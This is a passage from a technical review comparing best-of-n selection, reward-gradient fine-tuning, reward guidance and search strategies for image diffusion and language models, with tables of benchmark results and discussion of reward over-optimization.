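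### Which conditions the studies matched

No study in the table below equalized the methods' distance from the base model, and some training runs don't control it. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, leave out the KL penalty, citing earlier findings that it makes little difference to final performance.

| Comparison | Same base model? | Same reward? | Same distance from base? | Same independent judge? |
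|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues: best-of-4 against DDPO and DPO | Yes | No | No | Yes, GenEval and HPSv2 |
| Xie and colleagues against Liu and colleagues: selection against Flow-GRPO | No | Nearly; selection used a learned copy of the scorer | No | No; both methods aimed at GenEval |
| Ma and colleagues: DPO with and without search | Yes, but no search-only arm | No | No | No; every reported score guided the search |
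| Guo and colleagues: best-of-20 against DPO | Yes | Nearly; both learned from the same labeled images | No | Partly; GenEval, with training prompts in its style |
| Lee and colleagues: DAS search against DDPO and DRaFT | Yes | Yes | No, but they measured diversity | Yes, ImageReward |

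## Reward gradients: a tool that RLHF on text lacks

On the gradient view, the language-model experiments left out best-of-n's strongest competitor, which is training on the gradient of the reward.

### Where the gradient stops

Suppose a language model gives the word "six" a probability of 0.30 and "seven" a probability of 0.70. The sampling program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "six" if the number is below 0.30, or "seven" otherwise. If it draws 0.40, it writes "seven". Raising the probability of "six" to 0.31 would change neither the word nor the reward. Once that probability passes 0.40, the word changes to "six" and the reward jumps. The slope of the reward is zero on both sides of the jump, so backpropagation gives no useful gradient for the weights.

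A denoising step can be random too, but its randomness doesn't block the gradient. A stochastic sampler computes

next latent = μ + σ × ε

where μ is the center that the network predicts, ε is freshly drawn noise and σ sets its strength. Once the program has drawn ε, a small change in μ moves the latent by the same small amount, so backpropagation can pass through the step. Kang and colleagues rely on this rearrangement, known as reparameterization. The obstacle in text is that tokens are discrete, and image models that sample discrete tokens face it as well.

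### One score or thousands of directions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO, the reinforcement learning method that appeared in several of the earlier comparisons. It uses a policy gradient, which estimates how to change the weights from scores alone. For each generated image, the training program adds up

(gradient of the log-probability of each denoising step) × (reward of the finished image)

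The update multiplies the gradient of every step's log-probability by the same number, the final reward. The gradient with respect to the predicted center μ is ε/σ, where ε is the noise the sampler drew and σ is its scale. The update therefore moves each prediction toward the noise that was drawn, and moves it further when the image scored well. Noise that spoiled a corner of a good image gets the same reward as noise that improved the image, and these errors cancel only over many images.

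Suppose, as a simple case, that the reward is a linear function of a latent with d numbers, and the program subtracts the average reward from each score. The direct gradient is then exact after one image. The policy gradient is right on average, but the expected squared error of a one-image estimate is d + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 × 512 image has 16,384 numbers, so the program would have to average over about 16,000 images to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient. Real training can make progress with much rougher estimates, because errors also average out over successive updates.

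### DRaFT and AlignProp

In the fall of 2023, Clark and colleagues published DRaFT and Prabhudesai and colleagues published AlignProp, two methods that train Stable Diffusion by backpropagating a reward through the sampling process. Both generate an image from random noise in 50 steps, decode it, score it, and propagate the gradient of the score back to the weights.

Memory was the main obstacle, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported that this takes about a terabyte for a single image. They halved that by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices (LoRA), which left 800,000 parameters to train instead of 800 million. Discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them when needed reduced the total to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU.

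Clark and colleagues report that their method maximized scores from a model of aesthetic quality more than 200 times faster than DDPO. DDPO took 50,000 reward evaluations to reach a score of 7.4. On identical hardware, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score on the preference model HPSv2 that DDPO took about 23 hours to reach. In paired comparisons, people preferred AlignProp's image to DDPO's for quality 82% of the time and for its match to the prompt 64% of the time.

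Backpropagating through more denoising steps did not always help. Clark and colleagues trained models on HPSv2 with gradients through only the last few steps, and measured the score on new prompts.

| Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.270 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |

Each sampling step multiplies the gradient by another factor, so the gradient can explode over a long chain. Backpropagating through only the last step can be enough, because the network uses the same weights at every step and an update from the last step also changes the earlier ones. Clark and colleagues found that the tuned weights had to run for at least 10 to 20 steps to change an image substantially.

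Prabhudesai and colleagues reached a different conclusion about short chains. They got better results by randomly choosing how many steps the gradient passed through in each update than by always using one or ten. When the gradient passed through all 50 steps, their model collapsed within two passes through the training prompts and drew the same image for every prompt. The two papers agree only that full backpropagation is a poor choice.

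### Newer methods with and without gradients

Reinforcement learning for image models has improved since DDPO, so the early speed comparisons overstate the advantage reward gradients have today. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) compared recent methods on the generator FLUX.1-dev, using HPSv2 as the reward for all. DanceGRPO is a reinforcement learning method in the same family as Flow-GRPO. SRPO and HyperAlign train with reward gradients, while FreeDoM and DyMO use them only at inference.

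| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.307 | 1.02 | 0.265 | 15 |
| Best-of-20 | 0.311 | 1.12 | 0.267 | 300 |
| FreeDoM | 0.297 | 0.84 | 0.267 | 240 |
| DyMO | 0.300 | 1.06 | 0.271 | 300 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 1.14 | 0.234 | 15 |
| SRPO | 0.292 | 0.83 | 0.262 | 15 |
| HyperAlign | 0.361 | 1.25 | 0.260 | 20 |

Methods trained with reward gradients got both the highest and the lowest HPSv2 scores. The highest came from HyperAlign, which trains a second network to adjust the generator's weights for each prompt and denoising step. DanceGRPO scored almost as high on the target reward without reward gradients, but its images matched their prompts less well, as measured by CLIP.

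The paper's baselines may be weaker than they should be. In its tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp scored 0.2501 on HPSv2, against 0.2500 for the base model, although Prabhudesai and colleagues had measured a large gain on this reward. Best-of-20 raised HPSv2 by only 0.004, while in tests by Singhal and colleagues, best-of-4 raised SDXL's score by 0.007 even though it selected images by ImageReward rather than HPSv2.

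The difference in generation time is clearer. Training HyperAlign for FLUX took 12 GPU-hours, and it then generates each image 280 seconds faster than best-of-20. If both timings are for one GPU, the time saved equals the training time after about 154 images.

Other recent work tries to keep the gradient's information without the long chain of denoising steps. Kang and colleagues score an estimate of the finished image at each step, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the remaining steps. The usual clean-image estimate is poor when the latent is mostly noise, so they use a consistency model, a network trained to jump from a noisy latent to a clean image. Without it, the aesthetic score fell from 7.87 to 7.10. Replacing it with two ordinary denoising steps worked better than the usual estimate, but four steps made training unstable.

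### Guiding a single image

Developers can also use gradients without training the generator. In reward guidance, the sampler does some extra work at each denoising step:

1. It computes the clean-image estimate from the current latent.
2. It decodes the estimate and scores it with the reward model.
3. It backpropagates the score to the current latent.
4. It adds a small push in that direction to the normal denoising step.

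Every step includes a backward pass through the generator, the decoder and the reward model. The gradient direction is also only approximate. An early latent might lead to an image with five keys or one with seven, and its clean-image estimate is a blurry average of the possibilities. The score of that average can differ a lot from the average score of the finished images.

On FLUX, best-of-20 and the guidance method DyMO each took 300 seconds per image, but best-of-20 scored higher on both HPSv2 and ImageReward. Both guidance methods scored below the base model on HPSv2, the reward they were supposed to raise. According to Xie, Guo and Gong, optimizing a single image on large models of this type takes several minutes or more.

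Guidance did much better on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5. DyMO raised HPSv2 from 0.250 to 0.294 in 162 seconds. A local search without gradients reached only 0.274 in 250 seconds. The paper doesn't report best-of-n for this model, but at three seconds per image, it could have generated 54 candidates in the time DyMO took.

Some of the strongest inference-time methods, such as DAS, combine guidance with selection. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetic score while keeping all of the base model's diversity. As Oh, Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, DAS uses the reward gradient to propose each new latent, then weights the candidates to correct for the gradient's effect on the proposals and to favor the promising ones. Its success is therefore evidence for inference-time computing in general,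 but not for selection without gradients.

### Optimizing the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the image, so a program can improve the image by adjusting the noise. It generates an image, scores it, backpropagates the score through the whole sampler to the noise, changes the noise slightly, and repeats. After each change, it rescales the noise to the length typical of random noise, because the generator has learned to work only with noise of about that length.

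Clark and colleagues ran a method of this kind, DOODL, for 20 updates per image, which made generation about 60 times slower. Best-of-60 would take roughly as long and, if scores follow a bell curve, would raise the average reward by 2.3 standard deviations. Noise optimization has to raise it by more than that to be worthwhile. Jena and colleagues describe a faster variant, ReNO, for models that generate an image in a single step. The gradient then passes through only one step, but best-of-n also needs only one step for each new image.

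Ma and colleagues compared gradient search with zero-order search, which tries a few random changes to the current noise and keeps the best. They tested both on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, with an image classifier as the verifier. They counted each gradient update as three times the compute of an ordinary run of the sampler. At equal compute, gradient search improved faster at first but had no significant advantage as compute increased. It also needed more memory.

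This result is narrow in scope because the generator drew 256 × 256 images of named categories, a much simpler task than following a detailed prompt. Ma and colleagues expect gradients to help more with precise goals, such as editing part of an image. Still, their random search, which is best-of-n, often beat zero-order search on text prompts, so a gradient search that can't clearly beat zero-order search may not beat best-of-n either.

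Part of the difficulty is that a gradient only shows which small changes would raise the reward. An image with five keys may have to get worse before it can become a good image with six. Oh and colleagues studied this problem by asking a fast version of FLUX for specified numbers of objects, with a learned counter as the reward. Each method could call the reward model 1,000 times. Their method adjusted the starting noise with a mixture of gradient steps and random changes, then passed the result to a guided sampler.

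| How the program chose the starting noise | Counting error, simple prompts | Counting error, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At random (DAS) | 0.90 | 3.11 |
| Gradient search | 0.64 | 4.18 |
| Best of four gradient searches | 0.76 | 2.46 |
| Four linked searches | 0.96 | 1.73 |

Gradient search gave the lowest error on simple prompts but the highest on complex ones, where it did worse than random starting noise. The linked searches run at different reward strengths. Those with a weaker reward explore more widely, and the program periodically swaps what they find into the search that uses the full reward. The same counter guided the search and measured the errors, but on complex prompts the linked searches also scored higher than the best of four on an independent measure of how well images fit their prompts (0.66 to 0.61).

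### Rewards that have no gradient

Best-of-n and policy gradients need only a score, so they work with any reward. Black and colleagues trained models to produce images with small JPEG files, treating file size as a black-box score. They also had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each image in words, and rewarded images whose descriptions were close to the prompt. Gradients can't pass through these descriptions because they consist of discrete tokens, which is the same obstacle as in RLHF on text.

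Clark and colleagues recommend smooth substitutes, including a version of JPEG compression that they used to reward images that changed little when compressed. A judge's probability of answering "yes" also provides a gradient, although its yes-or-no answer does not. Even counting can have a usable gradient, as Oh and colleagues show with a learned counter. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* points out that a reward model trained to predict a person's preference is differentiable, even though the preference itself is not.

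If nothing else is available, a developer can score some images with the black box, train a network to predict those scores, and use the network's gradient. The generator then optimizes an approximation, which may be wrong for images unlike those the network was trained on. The gradient methods worked this way in Kang and colleagues' experiment with limited calls to the aesthetic scorer. The earlier method, SEIKO, ended with an average ImageReward of −1.08, which suggests that the images no longer fit their prompts. The new method ended with 1.10, so a learned substitute can work if training keeps the generator close enough to its base model.

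### Finding images that fool the reward model

Following a reward's gradient can raise an image's score without making the image better. Clark and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "mouse" and rewarding images that a classifier labeled "cat". The fine-tuned model drew mouse-shaped animals with cat-like texture. The base model would rarely draw such an image, so best-of-n would rarely return one.

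Ordinary preference rewards produce less obvious failures. Some of Clark and colleagues' models drew elaborate detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Their best model trained on HPSv2 raised that score by 0.084. Training with the same method on PickScore, another model of human preference, raised the HPSv2 score by only 0.018. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from features that HPSv2 scores highly but PickScore does not.

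Over-optimization also happens without reward gradients, which mainly make it easier to reach the region where the reward model fails. In the limited-call experiment by Kang and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ended with an ImageReward of −1.35, even lower than SEIKO's, and a lower aesthetic score. Ma and colleagues found that even random search lost variety as it drew more candidates.

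Several defenses reduce the damage. Clark and colleagues had the most success with shrinking the LoRA adjustment after training, which moves the model partway back toward its base, and less with stopping early or adding a KL penalty. Randomly switching off 95% of the reward model's internal signals did not prevent collapse. Jena and colleagues explain that this only creates a different reward to maximize.

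HyperAlign instead adds a second training goal that keeps the model close to images people preferred. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing this goal raised HPSv2 from 0.296 to 0.313 but lowered CLIP from 0.285 to 0.250, below the base model's 0.275.

### Why parity on text doesn't settle the matter

WebGPT and the experiments by Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with policy-gradient training, so their results are relevant mainly to DDPO and its successors.

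When scores follow a bell curve, best-of-n achieves most of the gain available at its KL divergence. A gradient method must therefore move further from the base model to gain much more, but it can do this with far less compute than drawing more images would take.

The FLUX results suggest how much further reward gradients can move a model than best-of-n can. HyperAlign raised HPSv2 almost 13 times as much as best-of-20 did. Under the bell-curve assumption, a gain that large would require a KL divergence of at least 290 nats, compared with 2 nats for best-of-20. The assumption is doubtful so far from the base model, and the best-of-20 baseline looks weak. Even if best-of-20 had gained three times as much, though, the required divergence would still be about 32 nats, and best-of-n would need more than 100 trillion images per prompt to reach it.

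Whether the extra distance helps users depends on how accurate the reward is. Human judgments could show how often it helps, but neither Prabhudesai and colleagues nor Xie, Guo and Gong included best-of-n in their human evaluations.

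## Compute-optimal inference: the language result and its image counterpart

So far, the comparison has been between best-of-n and fine-tuning. Language-model researchers have also found that a small model given many attempts can sometimes beat a much larger model given one. The usual source for this claim is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Its central idea is compute-optimal inference, which means choosing how to use a fixed inference compute budget for each prompt so that the answers are as accurate as possible.

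### How the language study spent its budget

Snell and colleagues tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They compared best-of-n with two other ways of using the same number of generated answers.

One was search with a step-level verifier, a model that scores every step of a solution, not just the final answer. To train it, the researchers sampled continuations from each intermediate step and estimated how often those reached the right answer. At inference, beam search used the scores to drop weak partial solutions early. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, for example, it samples 16 first steps, keeps the best 4, samples 4 continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

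The other method was revision. The researchers fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it learned to correct its earlier attempts. But the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the program kept every answer and chose among them with a verifier or a majority vote.

The best strategy depended on how hard the question was for the model. To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to each question, calculated the share that were right, and sorted the questions into five groups.

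- On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. The verifier was mostly right about these questions already, so searching harder mainly exploited its flaws. Some of the resulting solutions repeated empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.
- On the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n.
- On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

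Spending the whole budget on one long chain of revisions worked best for easy questions, while several shorter chains, each starting from a fresh attempt, often worked best for harder ones.

Choosing the best strategy for each group roughly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the compute. Search needed 16 answers instead of 64, and revision needed 64 instead of 256. The paper's abstract reports an advantage of more than four times, while its discussion reports two to four times. These figures exclude the 2,048 answers per question used to estimate difficulty, eight times the 256-answer budget. A more practical version estimated difficulty from the verifier's scores, without knowing the correct answers, but needed the same number of samples.

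### A small model against one 14 times larger

A fair comparison between model sizes has to include the cost of training. Snell and colleagues used a common approximation, in which pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token and generating text takes about two. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can match its total cost by multiplying its own inference computing by

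M + 3 × (M − 1) × (pretraining tokens / inference tokens)

The table applies this formula to M = 14 for the three workloads in the paper.

| Tokens generated in use, per pretraining token | Inference computing available to the small model, as a multiple of one answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions when use was light, but only on easier ones when use was heavy. The larger model was the better choice for hard questions, where extra attempts rarely helped the small one. The larger model gave only one answer per question, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done with search.

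### Later studies of language models

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) found that very small models can beat much larger ones on MATH-500 and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. But the best strategy depended heavily on the generator, the step-level verifier and the difficulty of the problem, so a strategy tuned for one generator and verifier may not suit another pair.

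In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, using AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a large compute budget, the best choice for every type of model was to sample many answers and take the most common one. Their recommendations did not depend on difficulty. With a small budget, the best choice depended on how the model had been trained.

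In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, beam search accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam widened. On AIME 2024, one large model got 33% with beam search and 83% with majority voting. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because their beam search used no step-level verifier and kept the partial answers to which the generator assigned the highest probability. But it shows that neither beam search nor a difficulty rule is a safe default.

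Majority voting, their most reliable method, has no simple equivalent for images. A program can count votes on an AIME problem because correct solutions all end in the same integer, but good pictures of six keys on a table have no shared final answer to count.

### Better noise instead of more steps

The closest image study is by Ma and colleagues, who began with the most obvious way to spend more computing on a diffusion model, taking more denoising steps. A sampler approximates a continuous path from noise to image, and smaller steps follow the path more closely. But they can't correct the network's errors about where the path should go, so the benefit soon runs out. They are also unlikely to help when the starting noise leads to five keys.

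Where the steps fall along the path can still matter. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) trained a scheduler to place a fixed number of steps differently for each prompt and starting noise, which improved how well images matched their prompts, including the number of objects.

Ma and colleagues instead searched for better noise, using three methods:

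1. **Random search** is best-of-n with independent starting noises.
2. **Zero-order search** makes local changes. It starts from one noise, tries a few others at a fixed distance from it, completes an image from each, moves to the best, and repeats.
3. **Search over paths** branches during denoising. It partly denoises a few latents, adds several different samples of fresh noise to each, denoises them again, and keeps the branches with the best clean-image estimates. Each round removes slightly more noise than it adds. With the paper's settings, the first round raises the noise level from 0.11 to 0.89 and then lowers it to 0.08, where 0 is a finished image.

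Each method had 2,880 function evaluations per prompt on FLUX.1-dev, enough for 96 complete images of 30 steps each. The prompts came from DrawBench. Each row of the table shows the score that guided the search.

| Score | No search | Random search | Local changes | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.79 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 6.31 |
| CLIPScore | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| ImageReward | 0.97 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.49 |

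Random search came first every time. It also came first when an ensemble of the three scores guided the search and a separate language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the images out of 100. Images made without search averaged 84.29, compared with 88.18 for random search and 87.25 and 86.84 for the other two methods.

In a different experiment, on a model that draws ImageNet categories, random search lost variety. The two local methods stayed closer to their random starting points and preserved more of it, so they may be useful to someone who needs a varied collection rather than one high-scoring image.

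Counting function evaluations also understates the computation used by methods that check unfinished images, because it leaves out the verifier. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) timed every method on the same type of GPU. On a small model, a search that pruned images during denoising did slightly better than best-of-n with the same number of evaluations but worse with the same running time. On FLUX, averaged over all time limits up to five minutes, best-of-n scored 0.60 on a benchmark of detailed prompts, local changes to the noise scored 0.57, and the two methods that checked unfinished images scored 0.51 and 0.44.

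In the language study, beam search had a clear advantage at small budgets and on questions of medium difficulty. The closest image methods showed no such advantage in the two image studies, but neither study grouped its prompts by the generator's success rate, so the averages could hide an advantage on prompts of medium difficulty.

### What more candidates buy

Ma and colleagues also measured how the grades given by the language model rose with the number of random-search iterations. PixArt-Σ is a much smaller image model than FLUX.

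| Search iterations | FLUX.1-dev | PixArt-Σ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.29 | 84.67 |
| 4 | 85.17 | 85.62 |
| 16 | 86.42 | 86.27 |
| 64 | 88.08 | 87.55 |

Each fourfold increase in search added between 0.6 and 1.7 points, so the grades rose very roughly with the logarithm of n. If scores follow a bell curve, theory predicts slightly slower growth, because the best of n draws is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average when n is large. *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula.

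Candidates don't all need full-quality denoising. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues used 250 evaluations for the final image but tried fewer for each candidate. With very few evaluations per candidate, the search improved quickly but leveled off early. More evaluations per candidate gave a better final result, with little benefit beyond about 50. They therefore searched with 50 evaluations per candidate and ran the full 250 only from the winning noise. A search budget of 5,000 evaluations then covers 100 candidates instead of 20.

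### Small image models against large ones

In the main image result, PixArt-Σ with search scored 85.62 when graded by the language model, while FLUX without search scored 84.29. Ma and colleagues estimate that PixArt-Σ used about a tenth as much compute as FLUX.

This isn't a clear counterpart to the language result, because PixArt-Σ scored higher than FLUX with the grader even before any search, by 84.67 to 84.29, and search only widened the small model's lead. Search did help PixArt-Σ match FLUX on two other measures, raising its ImageReward score from 0.70 to 0.97 and its CLIPScore from 0.68 to 0.71. However, both scores were part of the ensemble that selected the images, so they aren't independent checks.

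The estimate of a tenth also looks low. The score of 85.62 matches the one for four search iterations. One PixArt-Σ image takes about 6% of the compute for a FLUX image, so four should still take only about a quarter. But FLUX can use search too, and it scored higher again when both models used 16 or 64 iterations.

The ImageNet experiments give a cleaner comparison, because the three models had the same design and differed in size. With a small inference budget, the middle model with search beat the largest model without it. The smallest model started too far behind for search to make up the difference. Snell and colleagues found the same limit on their hardest questions.

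However, Ma and colleagues counted only the compute used for each image, while Snell and colleagues also counted the compute saved by training a smaller model. If training were included, a small image model could generate many more candidates per request for the same total compute, at least if its users didn't request too many images.

Search looks less favorable when measured by running time. Rawal and colleagues compared two sizes of Wan 2.1, a video generator that they used for still images. With their search method, the 1.3-billion-parameter version needed 300 seconds to reach about the same score that the 14-billion version reached in 120 to 150. The longer wait could still be worthwhile for someone whose GPU can't hold the larger model.

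### Which prompts deserve more images

Ma and colleagues gave every prompt the same budget. For pass/fail goals, it is easy to see why this wastes computing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, another attempt after the first k raises the chance of at least one success by

(1 − p)ᵏ × p

*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses this formula to divide a budget among prompts for language models. For the six-key prompt, where p is 20%, a fifth image adds 8 percentage points. It would add only 0.009 points if p were 90%, and 0.1 points if p were 0.1%. The method therefore gives larger budgets to prompts that are hard but solvable, and smaller ones to prompts that are easy or that the model probably can't solve.

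Estimating p doesn't require thousands of samples. For language models, *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) estimates difficulty while working through a set of questions and shifts compute toward those most likely to benefit. For image editing, *From Scale to Speed* (2026) makes one attempt, scores it, and uses the score to set how many attempts to allow. With a minimum of 1 attempt and a maximum of 16, the simplest version of its formula allows 9 attempts when the first gets half the maximum score and 16 when it gets zero.

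This last rule gives the largest budgets to the edits that went worst, including any that the model can't do at all. The formula for p suggests using little compute on those impossible edits. But one bad attempt isn't enough to tell whether a prompt is hopeless or the draw was unlucky, so a large budget after a low score may be reasonable at first.

A program can also stop when it succeeds. For the six-key prompt, best-of-16 with a perfect counter succeeds 97% of the time and always draws 16 images. Drawing up to 16 images one at a time and stopping at the first success gives the same 97% with an average of 4.9 images. Real systems save less. *RAISE* (2026), which refines images over several rounds and stops early on easy prompts, used an average of 18.6 images per prompt on GenEval and 21.2 on the harder DrawBench, with a limit of 32.

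Stopping at the first success requires a definition of success, and a beauty score has no pass mark. Unlike in pass-or-fail tasks, the gain from extra images also doesn't depend on the prompt's average score. Under the bell-curve assumption, going from 4 images to 16 raises the expected best score by 0.74 standard deviations of that prompt's scores. The extra images should therefore go to the prompts whose scores vary most between attempts, which need not be the hard ones.

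In *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, a study of neural networks that plan delivery routes, Bae (2026) notes a related difference between pass/fail and continuous scores. When answers either pass or fail, another attempt helps most on problems of intermediate difficulty, so the average difficulty of a set of problems matters. In route planning, where the score is continuous, the gain from dividing attempts unevenly depended on how much difficulty varied between problems.

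A method that uses the distribution of scores directly may therefore transfer better to images than Snell and colleagues' five difficulty groups. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) propose one for language models in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. Their method estimates the upper tail of the rewards that could follow from each partial answer, then allocates more computation to the partial answers with the most promising tails. It achieved higher rewards than best-of-n with the same amount of computation. Applying it to diffusion would require a usable equivalent of a partial answer.

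### Revising an image

An image model usually can't read its earlier attempts as a language model can, but an editing model can change a finished picture. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) divides its budget between generating several images in parallel and editing them over several rounds. After each round, a critic model chooses whether to keep editing an image, return to its previous version, start again, or stop. The verifier then selects the best image overall. This is close to the mix of fresh attempts and revisions that worked well on harder MATH questions.

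Each edit can damage something that was already right. *EditAgent* (2026) tested this by comparing two methods on 144 requests to edit existing pictures. One method repeatedly edited its own output, guided by comments from a vision-language model. The other started every attempt from the original picture, made two attempts at a time, and rewrote the instructions if neither of the first two was acceptable. Five professional Photoshop editors, who did not know which method had produced which result, preferred the parallel attempts in 102 cases and the repeated edits in 28, with 14 ties.

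This reverses the small advantage that Snell and colleagues found for revision, but the tasks differ. An edited photograph has to stay faithful to its source, and small changes to faces or backgrounds build up over several rounds. A new picture of six keys has no original to match, and *EditAgent* cites earlier evidence that repeated refinement helps when generating from a text prompt. The parallel method in *EditAgent* also used feedback to rewrite instructions, so the result favors restarting from the source, but not necessarily plain best-of-n.

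### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Because MATH problems have known answers, Snell and colleagues could check whether accuracy had improved, even though they had to select answers with an imperfect verifier. They could therefore see that even best-of-n easily exploited their first step-level verifier, which they had trained on existing human labels. They suspected that these labels, which covered another model's solutions, didn't suit their own model's.

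Image verifiers often rank the same images differently. In the experiments on FLUX, choosing images by aesthetic score lowered the average CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69, and choosing by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68. The aesthetic model tends to give stylized pictures high scores even when they depart from the prompt, while an ugly picture can get a high CLIPScore if it matches the prompt.

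The best verifier also differed between benchmarks. The ensemble got the highest grades from the language model on DrawBench, but ImageReward beat it in every category of T2I-CompBench. Selecting by aesthetic score there lowered the texture accuracy score from 0.63 with no search to 0.58.

The grades are partly a matter of taste. After 64 iterations on FLUX, the grade for originality rose by 7.8 points, emotional resonance by 5.4, and accuracy to the prompt by 4.5. Visual quality rose by only 0.6, and internal consistency didn't change. Ma and colleagues treat the grader as a substitute for human preference, but a person who only wanted an accurate picture would benefit less than the overall grade suggests.

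Rawal and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge can inflate a result. When ImageReward both selected the images and graded them, their method scored 270% higher than a single image. The same setup gave gains of 40% with HPSv3, a newer preference model, and 26% with VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether the image fits the prompt. When general vision-language models were used only to select images, all three scores rose by a more believable 6% to 14%.

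Those general models have a simpler weakness. They give too many equal scores, so best-of-n has to pick among the top images at random. When asked to rate images from 1 to 10, the verifier produced a tie for first place on more than 80% of prompts, and on about 30% of prompts at least 20 candidates shared the top score. Rawal and colleagues reduced the problem by using the ratings to remove weaker candidates and then asking the verifier to compare the remaining images in pairs.

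A poor verifier can stop the gains almost immediately. *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2025) avoids a separate verifier so that the whole system can fit on an ordinary home GPU. It judges starting noises by Stable Diffusion's own attention maps, which show which parts of the latent respond to which words. In one test with pairs of animals, the share of favorable judgments by GPT-4o rose from 53% to 79% after 10 noise evaluations. After 300, it was 78%, so the additional selection added nothing. The methods also adjust the image during denoising, so selection doesn't explain all of the initial jump.

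Step-level verifiers are even harder to build for images. Wan, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* that judging an intermediate step means checking objects and spatial relations as well as whether the text makes sense. This often requires a separate vision-language model or reward model, which adds to the compute needed for every check.

### Cheap drafts and planned schedules

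Rawal and colleagues took the idea of using less compute per candidate further than Ma and colleagues had. Their method, Flash-BoN, makes many rough drafts, chooses one, and finishes only that one at full quality. It saves compute on the drafts by stopping denoising early, skipping some of the network's layers, and predicting some internal results from earlier steps instead of computing them. The researchers tune this combination once for each generator, using 120 prompts, to find the fastest drafts that still resemble the finished images.

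The advantage over best-of-n was small on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan and larger on bigger models, where each full image takes more compute. On the detailed-prompt benchmark, the time-averaged score for FLUX rose from 0.60 to 0.68. Drafts helped most with spatial relations and comparisons, which depend on the overall layout. They helped less with counting and fine attributes, because these are hard to judge from a rough picture. For an image of six small keys, a developer might need better drafts and so could make fewer of them. Choosing the shortcuts at random gave drafts so poor that the method did worse than best-of-n.

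Cao and colleagues studied a different allocation problem, which is deciding which denoising steps should get the most candidates. Their sampler tries several samples of fresh noise at each step and keeps the best. They show that the expected gain at a step is approximately the step's sensitivity multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, where sensitivity is how much the choice of noise at that step affects the final score.

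Suppose one of two steps is three times as sensitive as the other, and the budget is eight candidates. Using four at each step gives an expected gain of 3 × 1.03 + 1.03, or 4.12. Using six at the sensitive step and two at the other gives 3 × 1.27 + 0.56, or 4.37, the highest of any split. This is only 6% better than the even split, but the advantage grows as the difference in sensitivity increases.

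Their algorithm, GAINS, measures the sensitivities in advance on a small set of examples. Search mattered most in the early steps for Stable Diffusion and in the middle steps for the diffusion model EDM. During generation, GAINS moves on from a step early if recent candidates have brought little improvement and their scores barely differ. Cao and colleagues prove that a schedule that adapts to each image can do badly in the worst case, so they let GAINS depart only slightly from its planned schedule.

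GAINS reportedly matches an even schedule with 20% to 50% fewer evaluations. The evidence is stronger for EDM than for Stable Diffusion. On EDM, GAINS reached a brightness score of 0.989 with half the budget the even schedule used to reach 0.979, a difference of more than two standard errors. On Stable Diffusion, the 50% saving rests on compressibility scores of 0.895 and 0.889, which differ by about one standard error over 20 runs. The only verifiers in these experiments were brightness and file size, which a program can measure exactly. The savings may not carry over to a reward model that has to predict from a blurry, half-finished image whether there will be six keys.

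## No tokens to search over: judging unfinished images

Best-of-n scores only finished outputs, so it works the same way for text and images. Guided search has to choose between unfinished outputs. On the token view, tokens make this choice possible, which would explain why guided search has helped language models more than diffusion models.

### What tokens offer a search

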